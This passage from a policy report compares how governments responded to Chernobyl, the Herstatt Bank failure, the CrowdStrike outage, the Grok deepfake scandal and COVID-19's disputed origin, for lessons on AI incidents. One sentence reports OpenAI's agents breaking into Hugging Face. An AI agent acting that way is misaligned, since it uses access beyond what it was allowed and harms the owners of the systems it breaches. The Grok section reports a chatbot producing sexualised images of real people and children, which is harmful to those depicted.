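The delay let rumours spread. On 29 April the American news agency UPI quoted an unnamed source in Kiev who put the dead at 2,000, and a few days later the New York Post reported that 15,000 bodies had been buried. The official Soviet death toll was then two. Western governments could not check any of these numbers, and many people assumed that the Soviet government, having hidden the accident, was also hiding deaths.

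Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak publicly about the accident until a televised address on 14 May. He put the number of deaths at nine and accused Western politicians and newspapers of using the disaster for an anti-Soviet campaign. He was right that the death tolls reported in the West were inflated, but they had spread partly because his officials had released so little information.

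These were rival narratives, meaning incompatible causal stories that different governments backed. Western governments described a secretive state that had endangered its neighbours. Gorbachev described an accident that hostile governments had exploited. Both stories, however, supported official reporting of nuclear accidents, which would prevent another cover-up if Western governments were right and another set of rumours if Gorbachev was right. Leaders of the G7, meeting in Tokyo nine days after the explosion, had called for a convention that would oblige governments to report nuclear accidents. Gorbachev proposed an international system of prompt warning, help for countries that had accidents, and a conference in Vienna, where the IAEA is based.

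The Swedish regulator published information as it came in and received as many as 2,000 calls a day, but it found that this openness did not always improve its credibility. Agencies used different units, early estimates needed correcting, and people could not see why officials called the risk negligible but told them not to eat parsley. Exaggerated accounts of radiation in Sweden appeared in other countries, and foreign tourism to Sweden fell.

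### Operators' errors or a bad design?

The Soviet government gave foreign experts its explanation at an IAEA meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. More than 500 experts from 62 countries attended. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the agency, then wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1.

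According to INSAG-1, the staff wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. The operators let the reactor's power fall too low. To raise it, they withdrew most of the control rods, which limit the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. They also switched off several safety systems, some of which would have shut the reactor down and ended the test.

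The reactor's RBMK design made this very dangerous. The water that cooled the fuel also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when more water boiled, the reaction sped up and the extra heat boiled still more water. At full power other effects outweighed this one, but below about a fifth of full power they did not, and the test took place at about 6 percent. Soviet experts calculated that the reactor's output reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds.

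The panel provisionally attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. The emphasis on errors came from the Soviet delegation, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, and it allowed Soviet officials to blame a few people at one plant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals also endorsed it because they had to persuade an anxious public that such an accident could not happen at home.

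In 1991 a Soviet commission reassessed the accident, and in 1992 the panel revised its findings in a second report, INSAG-7 (listed by the agency as *The Chernobyl Accident*, 1993). The panel stood by its general conclusions about the causes but put much more weight on the reactor's design. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When fully withdrawn rods were driven in, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore have set off the surge. Engineers had noticed this effect at Ignalina in 1983 but had not corrected it. The panel also withdrew some of the charges against the operators. For example, INSAG-1 had said that safety procedures forbade continuous running below a certain power level, but no such rule had existed.

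Neither report ended the argument. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, disputed INSAG-7 as well. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected its explanation of how boiling began in the core. The Chemical Engineer's *New theory could re-write Chernobyl history* reports a much later challenge from Lars-Erik De Geer, who had helped to reconstruct the cloud's path to Sweden. He and colleagues argued from new isotope evidence that the first explosion was nuclear and not a burst of steam.

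### Two conventions in five months

Diplomats could build on an existing agency and its guidelines. The IAEA already had 113 members, including both superpowers, and in 1983 and 1984 it had drawn up guidelines on emergency help and on which accidents governments should report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the Soviet Union had helped write the reporting guidelines, which became the basis of the new treaty. Those guidelines were not binding, and the Soviet government had not followed them in April.

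The Soviet government quickly decided to cooperate. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, visited Moscow in early May, and by 9 May the government had told him that it was willing to provide information. On 21 May the agency's board called for experts to draft two agreements and for a separate technical meeting on the accident. The Soviet Union had 15 reactors of the Chernobyl type and ambitious plans for nuclear power, so it needed foreign governments to believe that it could run plants safely. The other governments had their own reasons to cooperate. The world had about 390 nuclear reactors, any country with reactors could have the next accident, and most delegations in Vienna wanted to restore public confidence in nuclear power.

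The diplomats worked faster than the engineers. On 1 July, three weeks before drafting began, Physics Today (1986) covered the accident under the title *Cause and Impact of Chernobyl Accident Still Hazy*.

| Date in 1986 | Work on the conventions | What foreign experts knew about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Drafting has not begun | The cause is still unclear |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from 62 states write and agree both texts | The Soviet Union has not yet presented its full explanation |
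| 25 to 29 August | The texts are ready | Soviet experts present their explanation in Vienna |
| 26 September | Governments adopt both conventions | INSAG-1 is available, with provisional conclusions |

Experts from 62 states agreed on both texts by consensus in under four weeks, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a government to warn affected states and the IAEA at once when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety there. The government must report the time, the place, the expected spread of the release and the "assumed or established cause". The drafters therefore expected governments to send warnings before the cause was certain.

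The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how a country asks for help. That country normally directs the work on its own territory and must protect the foreign teams and their equipment. A state that receives a request must answer promptly but does not have to send help.

On 26 September, 94 delegations adopted both conventions without a vote, and 50 countries signed them immediately. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and entered into force on 27 October. Governments could apply it provisionally before ratifying it.

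The drafters reached agreement partly by leaving out provisions that would have divided them. Italy wanted a duty to report any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. Iran wanted to include nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, and he argued that weapons accidents posed too small a risk to the public to justify detailed obligations. Under the compromise, Article 3, states "may" report other accidents but do not have to. All five recognised nuclear powers made voluntary promises to report weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour.

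The conventions also left liability for later. West European governments estimated their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for deciding who was liable. Its argument about the food had a little merit, since Jensen and Lindhe call the Swedish grazing limit very conservative. But regulators had to choose their limits before they had measured much, and the Swedish institute observed that countries had ended up with reasonably similar ones. If the conventions had required a ruling on compensation, the Soviet Union would have had a strong reason not to sign.

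The threshold for reporting was a weakness too. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said his government had been slow to speak because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. A government that makes the same mistake today could decide that it does not yet have a duty to report. Governments can also ask for the information they provide to be kept confidential. Blix defended the treaty by rightly pointing out that an obligation is different from a guideline, but no inspector can force a government to send the warning. Russia was a party to the convention when the ruthenium cloud appeared in 2017.

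Governments had to agree that the release came from a Soviet reactor, because a reporting treaty would have been of little use if the Soviet Union still denied the accident. They did not have to agree on why the reactor exploded. The drafters finished before they had heard the Soviet explanation, and INSAG-7 later changed the accepted account without affecting any treaty article. Knowing that a power plant had failed and that no one had set off a bomb was enough to write rules on warning and help.

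Rules on how to build and run reactors were harder to agree on. Blix said in September 1986 that the IAEA would consider mandatory safety standards, but governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Uncertainty about the accident's mechanism may have contributed to the delay, but so may governments' dislike of letting outsiders decide how they run their power stations.

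### Answers to the five questions

1. **How soon outsiders knew the source, and when those concerned admitted it.** Swedish scientists had narrowed it to five Soviet sites by about 13:00 on 28 April, some six hours after the alarm at Forsmark. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.
2. **Where the harm landed.** The deaths and most of the contamination were in the Soviet Union. Fallout also reached much of the rest of Europe, where it mainly damaged food, farming and trade.
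3. **Whom governments and the public blamed.** Western governments blamed Soviet secrecy, and Gorbachev blamed the West for exploiting the accident. Soviet courts punished the plant's staff, and the panel's second report shifted much of the blame to the reactor's designers.
4. **What already existed.** The IAEA had both superpowers as members and non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents and giving help.
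5. **What governments built, and how fast.** They adopted two treaties in five months, and the one on notification was in force a month later. They created no new organisation, but they raised the IAEA's yearly safety budget from $6 million to $8 million. Compensation and binding rules on reactor safety were not part of the package.

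## Failures traced to one company: Herstatt Bank, CrowdStrike and Grok

Some shocks start inside a company, with no government at fault. Negotiators then do not need a culprit state to sign, whereas in 1986 they needed the Soviet Union. But they may also decide there is nothing to negotiate, because a government can fine, sue or close a careless company under its own law. The Chatham House team has this worry about crises with an easy culprit.

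The worry matters for AI because a handful of companies run the most capable systems. An incident may well be traced to one company, as happened in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three other cases help to test the worry: Herstatt Bank, a German bank that failed in 1974; CrowdStrike, an American security firm whose software crashed millions of computers in 2024; and Grok, a chatbot that digitally undressed people in photographs around the turn of 2026. In each case the public could soon name the company and the harm crossed borders, but only Herstatt's failure led to a new international body.

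### Herstatt: closed in Cologne, owing dollars in New York

Bankhaus Herstatt was a private bank in Cologne. After the major currencies began to float in 1973, banks could win or lose large sums by betting on exchange rates, and Herstatt lost heavily. German supervisors had received early and repeated warnings about its dealings but did little before closing it on 26 June 1974.

German regulators closed Herstatt after the banking day had ended in Germany, when it was still morning in New York. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (2015), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, explains that several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and never received the dollars they were due in New York.

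A currency trade consists of two payments, usually in two countries. Suppose that an American bank has agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million Deutschmarks for 10 million dollars, with both payments due on 26 June. The figures are invented, but the order of events is the real one:

1. During the German day, the American bank's agent in Germany pays 25 million Deutschmarks into Herstatt's account.
2. The German banking day ends, and the supervisors close Herstatt.
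3. In New York, the bank that holds Herstatt's dollars learns of the closure and stops making payments for it.
4. The American bank has given up its Deutschmarks and has only a claim on a bankrupt firm for the 10 million dollars.

If Herstatt had failed a day earlier, the American bank would still have had its Deutschmarks and could have sold them to somebody else. If the dollar had meanwhile risen from 2.50 to 2.55 Deutschmarks, the bank would have received about 9.8 million dollars, a loss of roughly 200,000. Because Herstatt failed between the two payments, about fifty times as much was at risk. The American bank might also have promised those dollars to a third bank that afternoon, so the default could have left banks that had never dealt with Herstatt short of money.

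Neither country could remove this danger alone. German supervisors decided when to close a German bank but had no authority over payments in New York. American officials could watch those payments, but they knew less about the bank's condition and had no say in when it closed. If the Germans had acted earlier, they would have spared Herstatt's trading partners, but the next bank to fail between the two payments of a currency trade would have caused the same trouble.

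### A committee in six months, a remedy in thirty years

The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich industrial countries, already met regularly in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They gathered in the early autumn to calm the markets. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, they set up a Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices at the end of 1974, and it first met in February 1975. It is now called the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. A failure that everyone could trace to one bank had led to a standing international body in about six months.

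The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past* recounts that the governors considered an early-warning system to prevent future crises, but this shrank into an "informal sharing of gossip". The committee spent its first years comparing national practices and trying to ensure that every bank had at least one national supervisor. A bank with branches abroad could escape close attention both at home and in the countries where it had opened them. Stricter supervision also costs banks money, so a country that tightened its rules alone risked losing business to countries with laxer rules.

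The remedies came much later. The committee had no power to bind its members, and according to *International banking regulation*, there were no global banking rules until the Basel Capital Accord of 1988, which followed the Latin American debt crisis. Schenk (2024), in *Moving money*, finds that banks took almost 30 years to develop an institutional response to the danger they still call "Herstatt risk". Since 2002 a specialised bank called CLS has settled many currency trades by holding each side's payment until the other side has paid.

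Herstatt's failure was only part of the reason for the Basel Committee's creation. Banks also failed in Britain and the United States around the same time, so central bank governors could not treat bad supervision as a purely German problem. Meanwhile, the German authorities founded the Liquiditäts-Konsortialbank to support sound banks that run short of cash.

### CrowdStrike: the same bad file everywhere

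CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file of new detection rules, and Windows machines that loaded the file crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

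CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two programs. The program that checked new files before release allowed for 21 inputs, but the program that applied the rules on customers' machines received only 20. The mismatch stayed hidden while the rule for the twenty-first input was a wildcard, which accepts anything, because the software did not need to read that input. The July file contained a real test for it, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, accessed invalid memory and crashed. CrowdStrike had no test for this situation. Its software also ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can bring down the whole computer.

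Silicon Republic reported that people quickly linked the outage to CrowdStrike, and that by the afternoon the company had issued a fix, ruled out a cyberattack and apologised through its chief executive, George Kurtz. About 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). CrowdStrike published its full technical explanation on 6 August, 18 days after the crash. By contrast, the accepted account of the mechanism at Chernobyl was still changing six years after the accident.

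Estimates of the damage come mostly from companies that sell insurance or risk analysis. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers the largest American companies, leaving out Microsoft. Parametrix, which insures firms against such outages, published these figures five days after the event:

| Sector | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|
| Health care | $1.938 billion |
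| Banking | $1.149 billion |
| Airlines (six companies) | about $860 million |
| Manufacturing (130 companies) | $36 million |
| All affected sectors | $5.4 billion |

Health care and banking bore 57 percent of the loss but earned 20 percent of the group's revenue. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of the loss.

Figures for other countries are rougher. Parametrix's chief executive put the worldwide loss at about $15 billion, according to Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes to cause $15 billion*. Kovrr's *The UK cost of the CrowdStrike incident* estimated £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion for Britain but acknowledged that such estimates were scarce. Australian business leaders expected the cost there to pass a billion dollars, according to ChannelNews' *Fortune 500 Companies Lost Around A$8.21 Billion In CrowdStrike Outage*. Even if these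 numbers are far too high, the harm crossed borders faster than the Chernobyl fallout did in 1986.

### Lawsuits, hearings and no treaty

After sending the 19 July file to everyone at once, CrowdStrike changed how it releases updates. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes a staged process in which each new file goes first to a small test group, then to larger groups of customers, and CrowdStrike can withdraw it at every step.

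Governments and courts responded within their own borders. Wolters Kluwer noted that the US Congress had called for Kurtz to testify and that customers might bring a class action. Another CrowdStrike executive appeared before a House subcommittee in September. Delta Air Lines, which had cancelled thousands of flights, sued CrowdStrike in October, and it sued back. The US Department of Transportation had already opened an inquiry into Delta, whose recovery was slow.

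No treaty, international body or standing procedure between governments is known to have resulted from the CrowdStrike outage. The closest candidates began before it. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes financial firms manage the risks of depending on technology suppliers, took effect in January 2025, but legislators had adopted it in 2022. Finance was the only sector with an international body ready to continue such work, the Financial Stability Board. It published a common format for reporting operational incidents in April 2025, but had started on it before the outage.

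In a second explanation of the outage, European competition policy shares the blame. Kovrr cites a 2009 agreement between the European Commission and Microsoft as one reason CrowdStrike's software had access to the Windows kernel. On this account, the remedy is to let Microsoft close off its system. This explanation had little effect on diplomacy. Nobody disputed that CrowdStrike had sent the file, and the company's fix worked whichever explanation was right.

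### Grok: one chatbot, many regulators

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, and it also runs inside his social network, X. Just before Christmas 2025 it gained an "edit image" button, according to an AFP report published by Antena 3, *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Users could alter any picture on the platform, and some told Grok to remove people's clothes.

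Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok generated and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities and politicians among the people Grok depicted. One was Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, whom Grok showed in a bikini.

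The images clearly came from Grok, but the parties disagreed about who was responsible. X's safety account wrote in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which placed the fault with users. Vergnolle argues that the company removed its safeguards or never built them. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. X had also filed three yearly risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, that did not mention Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X a "low risk item".

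Governments responded separately, and they used different laws:

- **Britain.** The media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gave the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom reported that it had gathered its evidence and still had to decide whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots.
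- **The European Union.** The European Commission opened its own case against X under the Digital Services Act, which Vergnolle described as unfinished on 3 December. EU legislators also added a ban on AI tools for making such images to the AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December.
- **Indonesia and Malaysia.** Both blocked access to Grok in January and restored it within weeks, after X had promised safeguards.
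- **The United States.** California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and private plaintiffs went to court. One lawsuit accuses the company of training Grok on child abuse material.

Pressure from regulators changed the product, but the results were uneven. At Ofcom's urging, SpaceXAI blocked people from using the standalone service to create images of real people in revealing clothes, and later stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform in June. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reported in October that Reuters had earlier found Grok still sexualising pictures even when users said the subject had not consented.

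The EU ban came closest to a joint response. It applies in 27 countries, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Legislators could move quickly because they were already revising the AI Act when the scandal broke. They approved the revision in May, about five months after the scandal.

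Enforcement has lagged behind the law. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the ban. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities that must apply the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

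### The five questions side by side

| Question | Herstatt, 1974 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Grok, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon outsiders knew the source, and when those concerned admitted it | The same day, when supervisors closed the bank | The same day, with an apology from the company | Within days; X accepted that misuse occurred but held users responsible |
| Where the harm landed | Banks in New York and other financial centres, as well as in Germany | Hospitals, banks and airlines in many countries | People depicted in the images, in many countries |
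| Whom governments and the public blamed | The bank's managers, and German supervisors for acting late | CrowdStrike, and in some accounts a 2009 EU agreement | X and xAI |
| What already existed | Regular meetings of the G10 governors | Financial regulators had a forum; other sectors had little | EU laws on platforms and AI; an informal network of online-safety regulators |
| What governments built, and how fast | A standing committee in about six months | No known international institution | No new international institution; an EU-wide ban, approved after about five months and in force after eleven |

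### Was national law enough?

There is a good case that the CrowdStrike failure did not call for a new international institution. The company had strong commercial reasons to admit the fault and repair it, and one repair worked in every country. Customers could sue, switch suppliers or stagger updates across their machines. A duty to warn foreign governments, like the one in the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, would have helped little, because the machines crashed before any ministry could have passed on a warning.

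Other suppliers could still repeat CrowdStrike's mistake. A health minister in London cannot inspect how an American firm tests its code, but can require British hospitals to keep backup systems and delay updates on some computers. Another company could still deny its fault or fail to understand it, and foreign governments would then have no right to its records.

Grok is a harder case because countries could act against it on their own. Most already prohibited sexual images of children, and Indonesia and Malaysia showed that a government can block a service. SpaceXAI could also restrict what users with British internet addresses did without changing the product elsewhere, whereas the Deutschmark market could not be divided by country. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition and asks whether it should have enforced its existing rules more vigorously.

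National restrictions protect residents as users, however, and the victims are often not the users. A British block does not stop someone abroad from altering a British woman's photograph, and the altered picture can reach Britain through any website. If the company and the user are both in other countries, her regulator has to persuade foreign authorities to act. Existing agreements on evidence and criminal cases may make this possible, so better cooperation is needed more than a new organisation. The problem is also politically awkward. Vergnolle reports that the American administration has put intense pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act, and when a government defends its company, a dispute about one firm becomes a dispute between states.

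West Germany did not do this for Herstatt. Its central bank sat with the others in Basel, and it had no national prestige at stake in a failed private bank. Blaming one company probably helped, because the governors could discuss supervision without any government first admitting fault. They could also start with an inexpensive committee that had no binding powers. The Chatham House team's worry therefore holds when governments think that punishing the firm removes the danger. After Herstatt, governments had reason to think otherwise, because every international bank traded currencies in the same way.

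One sign of a gap like Herstatt's is that foreigners can suffer even when a national regulator uses its powers properly. The same could happen in an AI incident if a regulator ordered a company to switch off a dangerous model at once while hospitals and payment systems abroad were relying on it. The order might be lawful and even wise, but the regulator would have no duty to warn the countries losing the service, and those countries would have no say in when it stopped. Fining the developer would not solve that problem, because the next shutdown could involve a different company.

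## COVID-19's disputed origin: worldwide harm without an agreed source

In the cases so far, outsiders learned within days where the harm had started. But governments still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began, nearly seven years after doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed an unfamiliar pneumonia. The harm reached every country. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, has received reports of more than 7 million deaths and estimates that the true number is 20 million or more.

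COVID-19 caused harm worldwide, yet governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic treaty, and by November 2026 it was still not open for signature. They agreed on nuclear accident treaties faster after Chernobyl, which suggests that cross-border harm alone is not enough to speed agreement.

### An infected animal or a laboratory accident

In November 2021 the WHO appointed a panel of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, to study where the virus came from. The panel's report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, 2025), found no verified infection anywhere before December 2019 and concentrated on two explanations.

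One explanation is spillover, in which an animal virus infects a person, either directly or through another species that people farm or trade. The virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak started in bats and reached people through civets, small wild mammals sold for food. The other explanation is a laboratory incident, in which a researcher catches the virus while collecting samples or through a safety failure in the laboratory. This explanation doesn't require an engineered virus, since a laboratory can also leak a natural one.

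Most of the evidence for spillover comes from Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold live wild animals as well as seafood. Investigators identified 174 people who fell ill in December 2019. Among those whose movements they could establish, about a third had a link to the market, but 45 percent had not been to any market. Many patients with no link to the Huanan market lived near it, although doctors may have searched hardest for cases in that district. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and DNA from animals that can catch it, but a swab can't show whether an infected animal or an infected trader left the virus there. No animal from the market tested positive, but officials closed the market on 1 January 2020, and many of the animals had probably gone before anyone could test them.

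Scientists have also not found the virus's immediate ancestor. The closest known relative, from a bat in Laos, matches 96.8 percent of the virus's genome, which is about 30,000 letters long, leaving about 950 differences. American intelligence analysts expect the immediate ancestor to match more than 99 percent, which would leave fewer than 300 differences. These percentages are only a rough guide to ancestry, because coronaviruses swap stretches of their genomes with one another.

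The case for a laboratory incident is mostly circumstantial. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, and it held a sample of another relative of the virus, though one too distant to be the source. Supporters of this explanation also point to the furin cleavage site, a short section of the virus's spike that a human enzyme can cut, which helps the virus enter cells. The virus's closest known relatives lack this site, but several other coronaviruses have similar ones, so it could have arisen naturally.

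Certain findings would nearly settle the question. A farm animal sample taken before the outbreak would strongly support spillover if it contained a near-identical virus. Antibodies in people who supplied animals to the market would also strongly support spillover if those people were infected before the first known cases. A record showing that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus, or a very close relative, would support an accident. Staff illnesses or a safety breach in late 2019 would be weaker evidence, because respiratory illness is common in autumn.

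The panel judged spillover better supported but could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident. Even this cautious conclusion divided its members. Those from China, Russia and Cambodia asked to keep their names off the report, a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication, and a Cuban author recorded her objection to evaluating a laboratory incident as a possible origin. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original 27 members repeated that the origin could not be known for certain without more data.

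### The missing evidence

According to WHO's panel, the evidence that China has not provided includes:

- **Early virus sequences.** Chinese researchers uploaded 508 sequences from patients infected in January and February 2020 to a national database, which has not released them.
- **The animal trade.** The panel asked where the market's animals came from, which farms supplied them, and how officials chose and tested samples.
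- **Laboratory records.** These include research records, staff health records and safety audits from the Institute of Virology and Wuhan's disease-control centre.

Members of an international team that visited China in 2021 received verbal assurances from the institute but did not inspect its safety arrangements. The Chinese government later refused requests for audits and staff interviews and proposed investigating laboratories in other countries. China says it has shared all relevant data, according to Science-Based Medicine. The Chinese disease-control agency released genetic data from the market swabs only in 2023, more than three years after collecting them.

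Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) places much of the blame for the inconclusive report on the missing Chinese data, but Health Policy Watch reported that the panel also lacked access to important American and German intelligence reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, released two internal memos in June 2026 after a lawsuit. Its covering letter (ODNI, 2026) listed seven other agencies and departments that had withheld information from the memos.

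Laboratories everywhere could study the new virus, as Chernobyl's neighbours had studied the fallout, but its genome does not show how the first patient caught it. The evidence for that was in Chinese farms, hospitals and laboratories, and the Chinese government controlled access to it. A government that suspected one of its own laboratories of releasing a pathogen designed with AI might have similar control over the evidence.

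### Australia's call and the 2021 study

In April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the pandemic's origin. China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley, and in November it imposed duties on wine. China said it was enforcing ordinary trade rules, and its barley investigation had begun in 2018, so the trade measures may not all have been retaliation. But in November 2020 its embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the call for an inquiry.

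Other governments found wording that China could accept. In May 2020, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, asked the agency to identify the source of the virus. The resolution blamed no country and referred to a "zoonotic source", meaning an animal one, which left the laboratory explanation outside the stated task.

The WHO and China then agreed on the terms of a joint study, and foreign experts visited Wuhan early in 2021. The joint team's report, published on 30 March, rated a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The same day, fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan, protested that the study had come late and that the experts had lacked complete original data and samples. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. In July China rejected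 his proposal for a second phase of the study that included audits of Wuhan laboratories.

The objection to the study was sound even if the study's conclusion turns out to be right, because the team had too little information about the laboratories to justify such a strong rating. WHO (2025) quoted Tedros in June as saying that all hypotheses remained on the table.

### Divided agencies and confident governments

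American intelligence agencies have disagreed about COVID-19's origin since their first joint assessment. The confidence level they give describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely they think an explanation is. Low confidence usually means that the information is scarce, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability. An agency can therefore consider a laboratory incident more likely and still regard the evidence as weak.

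The WHO panel summarised the 2021 and 2023 assessments. For January 2025, Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter post that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes one of the memos released through the lawsuit. The National Intelligence Council, listed in the table, prepares joint assessments for the agencies.

| Date | Natural exposure more likely | Laboratory or research incident more likely | Undecided |
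|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the Council (low confidence) | FBI (moderate) | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low) | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low), CIA (low) | Apparently one |

ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) relays an NBC News report that the CIA's analysts had reviewed existing information and had no new intelligence. *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know of records it obtained, says officials were still planning a panel of outside experts on the virus's origin in January 2025. The memo does mention new reporting that led two agencies, whose names are redacted, to change their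 confidence levels.

In April 2025 the White House published *Lab Leak*, a web page that presents a laboratory leak as the pandemic's true origin. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* compares the page's arguments with the scientific replies and finds that they include no new study. The White House argues, for example, that all cases descend from a single introduction into humans, but genetic studies published in Science found two early lineages and linked them to at least two introductions. The argument from geography is harder to dismiss, because the outbreak began in Wuhan, which has a major coronavirus laboratory. But Wuhan also had markets selling animals that can carry such viruses, so location alone can't show which explanation is right.

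Less than two weeks later, China's State Council Information Office issued a white paper with the opposite account. It said that China's part of the search was finished, attributed the Wuhan outbreak to frozen goods from abroad, and suggested that the virus might have been circulating in the United States earlier than American officials claimed. WHO's panel disagreed that the work in China was complete and found no new evidence for the frozen-food theory. In a Chinese survey of more than 55 million cold-chain samples, only 1,455 tested positive, although the survey began after the pandemic had started.

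The American account became far more certain in June 2026 than it had been in the memo of January 2025. ODNI's announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treats the leak as established and accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute, of manipulating intelligence assessments. Fauci had denied under oath in 2024 that he took part in discussions with intelligence officials about viral research.

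The rival accounts of Chernobyl pointed to the same remedy, but the American and Chinese accounts of COVID-19's origin lead to demands that neither government is willing to meet. The American account implies that China should open its laboratories and answer for the deaths, and the Chinese account implies that investigators should turn to the United States.

### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

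Governments negotiated a pandemic treaty despite the dispute. On the day the 2021 study appeared, more than twenty national leaders called for such a treaty. Britain, Norway and South Korea joined both this appeal and the protest against the study. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024. In May 2025, a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the WHO Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day.

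The agreement covers prevention, including animal disease surveillance and laboratory safety, so countries can support it whichever explanation of COVID-19's origin they believe. It does not give the WHO power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, and it creates no body that can inspect a country's laboratories without that country's consent.

The agreement lacks an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would require countries to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly, and give them access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO about 20 percent of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, a WHO announcement from May 2026, countries need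 the annex before they can sign and ratify the agreement.

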